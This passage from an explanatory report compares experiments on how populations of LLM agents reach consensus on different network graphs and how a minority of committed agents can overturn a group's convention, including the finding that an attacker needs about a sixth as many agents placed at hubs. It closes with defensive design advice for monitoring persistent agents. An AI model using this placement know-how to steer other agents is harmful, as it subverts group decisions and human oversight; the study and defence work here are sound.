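- The mildly unequal graph also has a minimum degree of 4, but few agents have many more connections, and the average is 4.8.
- On the four-neighbour graph, every agent has exactly four neighbours, drawn at random.

GPT-4o, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B reached consensus fastest on the complete graph, followed by the hub graph, the mildly unequal graph and the four-neighbour graph. With 10,000 QwQ-32B agents, consensus took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the four-neighbour graph as on the complete graph, depending on the pair of words. With 16 neighbours per agent, consensus took at most 1.8 times as long for any pair. Llama showed no consistent order and was slowest on the complete graph for three pairs of words.

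The graph rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every graph. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run on the complete graph and "he" won 95% of runs on the four-neighbour graph. The reversal became more reliable in larger groups, so it was not chance.

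In the remaining two combinations, Llama agents on the complete graph never agreed. For "young" and "old", the four-neighbour graph and the mildly unequal graph produced consensus in every run at every size. For "more" and "less", only 10% of runs on the four-neighbour graph with 1,000 agents reached consensus, and none did with more agents. Smaller groups did eventually reach consensus on the complete graph, but took much longer than on the four-neighbour graph. With 100 agents and the words "more" and "less", consensus took an average of 955 rounds on the complete graph and 42 on the four-neighbour graph.

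Passaro and colleagues tested whether lasting neighbours made the difference by reshuffling all the connections before every interaction while keeping each agent's degree the same. The restored consensus on "young" and "old" disappeared. Agents apparently needed to meet the same few partners repeatedly before a local agreement could form and spread.

When a group was sure to reach consensus, reshuffling usually got it there faster. On the hub graph, the median reduction in time to consensus was 14%, and for the ten slowest combinations it was 45%. This fits the earlier calculation, in which redrawing partners mixed opinions faster than keeping them fixed in a ring. Fixed neighbours slow a group down when they agree on something that conflicts with what other neighbourhoods have agreed on, but for one pair of words the group needed fixed neighbours to reach agreement.

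### Where the committed agents sit

Passaro and colleagues then started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word and replaced some with agents committed to another. They defined the critical fraction as the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs. For each pair of words, they tested each word as the starting convention. They placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random positions, or at the positions with the fewest connections.

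| Graph and placement | Median critical fraction | Contact share of those agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub graph, hubs | 2.6% | about 16% |
| Hub graph, random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Hub graph, low-degree agents | 34.9% | about 17% |
| Mildly unequal graph, hubs | 6.4% | about 13% |
| Mildly unequal graph, random | 12.8% | 13% |
| Mildly unequal graph, low-degree agents | 15.4% | about 13% |

On the hub graph, an attacker thus needs about a sixth as many committed agents if they are placed at the hubs instead of at random. The order was the same in every condition, apart from ties.

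The last column, calculated from the graphs' degree distributions, shows that the three median thresholds on each graph correspond to almost the same share of contacts. This suggests that hubs have more influence because they take part in far more conversations, not because they are more persuasive in each one. The individual thresholds varied widely, from conventions that collapsed without any committed agents to conventions that held until more than 95% of the agents were committed.

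Random placement gives the committed agents the same share of contacts on every graph, so any remaining difference between graphs must have another cause. The complete graph and the four-neighbour graph make the cleanest comparison, because all agents within each graph have the same number of neighbours.

| Median critical fraction, random placement | Strong convention, four neighbours | Strong convention, complete | Weak convention, four neighbours | Weak convention, complete |
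|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| Phi-4 | 13% | 29% | 10% | 26% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 44% | 7% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31% | 24% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Conventions in GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups were easier to overturn on the sparse graph in both directions, and so were QwQ-32B's weak conventions. QwQ-32B's strong conventions showed no clear trend across the four graphs. Llama's strong conventions were harder to overturn on the sparse graph, while its weak conventions were so easy to overturn on every graph that the choice of graph had no detectable effect.

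Chance clusters of committed agents may explain why conventions are often easier to overturn on sparse graphs. If 10% of agents are committed, every agent on a large complete graph meets one in about a tenth of its interactions. If each agent instead has four fixed neighbours, about 5% of agents have at least two committed neighbours and hear the new word in at least half of their interactions. These agents can switch early and then help convert their other neighbours. But fixed neighbours who agree also reinforce one another, which might protect Llama's strong conventions. Passaro and colleagues did not repeat the committed-agent runs with reshuffled partners, so both explanations remain untested.

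### Committed agents that barely moved the average

Dhayalkar also included committed agents in simulations of 10,000 agents and got a very different result. Between 0% and 10% of the agents kept a credence of 0.95 throughout, while the others started with an average credence of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and updated for 30 rounds.

Raising the share of committed agents from 0% to 10% moved the final average by at most 0.15. Averaging alone would produce a much larger shift. If each agent reads one random neighbour per round and gives that neighbour's position half the weight, 10% committed agents close about 5% of the remaining gap every round. After 30 rounds, ordinary agents that started at 0.3 would be at about 0.81. The simulated agents moved much less, probably because each model also kept drifting towards its habitual answer.

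The committed agents did reduce how often groups counted as agreeing.

| Runs that ended in consensus | No committed agents | 10% committed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 91% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83% |

Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population instead of winning it over. Part of this result may come from the definition of consensus, which is a standard deviation below 0.12 among the final opinions. Suppose all the ordinary agents agree on exactly 0.3 while the 10% who are stubborn stay at 0.95. If the stubborn agents count, the standard deviation is 0.195, so the run fails the test. Consistent with this, the losses of consensus were largest for the four models whose groups reject false claims and so end far from 0.95 on them. But the definition cannot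 fully explain the result for Llama, which lost consensus in every run, including those on a true claim, where its groups end with high credence anyway. Measuring the spread among the ordinary agents alone would show how much they fragmented.

### Why the two results differ

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a partner's word | Estimate whether a claim is true |
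| Reason to follow others | Matching earns points | None beyond what the estimate suggests |
| Starting state | Full agreement on the other word | Averages of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 |
| Committed share | Raised until the group switches | At most 10% |
| Placement | Hubs, random or low-degree agents | No comparison of positions |
| Time limit | Up to 100,000 population rounds | 30 rounds |
| Outcome | Whether the convention changes | Average opinion and its spread |

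The task is probably the main reason for the difference. In the naming game, an agent loses points by keeping a word that its partners have dropped, so each agent that switches gives the others a reason to switch too. In Dhayalkar's task, agents gain nothing by agreeing, and most models already have some view on whether people use only a tenth of their brains.

The committed share also differs. A share of 10% is below most of the median thresholds for random placement, so it would have failed to overturn many of the conventions as well. Time matters less than the table suggests, since most of the conventions that Ashery and colleagues overturned fell within 30 population rounds. The starting states do not explain the contrast, because an established convention should be harder to shift than an undecided group, yet committed agents overturned conventions and hardly moved the undecided groups.

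A value deviation could follow either pattern. A committed agent may have little effect if the other agents have firm habitual priorities, as with the values that showed low susceptibility. But if the agents mainly need to agree, for instance on which of two acceptable policies to apply to customer complaints, a small committed minority might decide for everyone. Neither study tested values or let agents give reasons. Giving reasons could help the committed agents or expose them.

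### Testing speed and resistance separately

For GPT-4o and Phi-4, the four-neighbour graph was the slowest of the four graphs to reach consensus, and its consensus was the easiest to overturn. Slow agreement protects alternatives while a group is still deciding, but a designer cannot infer from convergence time how many persistent agents it would take to reverse the decision afterwards.

To test resistance to an agent that never changes its position, the designer can adapt the protocol for value deviations by keeping one agent's view fixed in every round instead of planting a single reply. Some runs should start from disagreement and others from settled agreement, and all should last as long as the real system will run. In small groups, the number of fixed agents is a more sensible measure than their percentage, since one agent among six is already 17% of the group.

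If the group adopts a persistent agent's position, contact share is probably the first thing to check. An agent that sends half of all messages can do more harm than several at the edge of the graph, so limiting how many agents read any single agent may help more than removing connections throughout the graph. Periodically restarting the group from its independent first answers would also limit how long a persistent agent can influence the others.

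Committed agents are fairly easy to find in logs because their position never changes, whatever they read. But an agent that correctly keeps answering 595 while five others answer 560 looks the same. The designer should therefore have a person or a test check a persistent agent's position before removing the agent.
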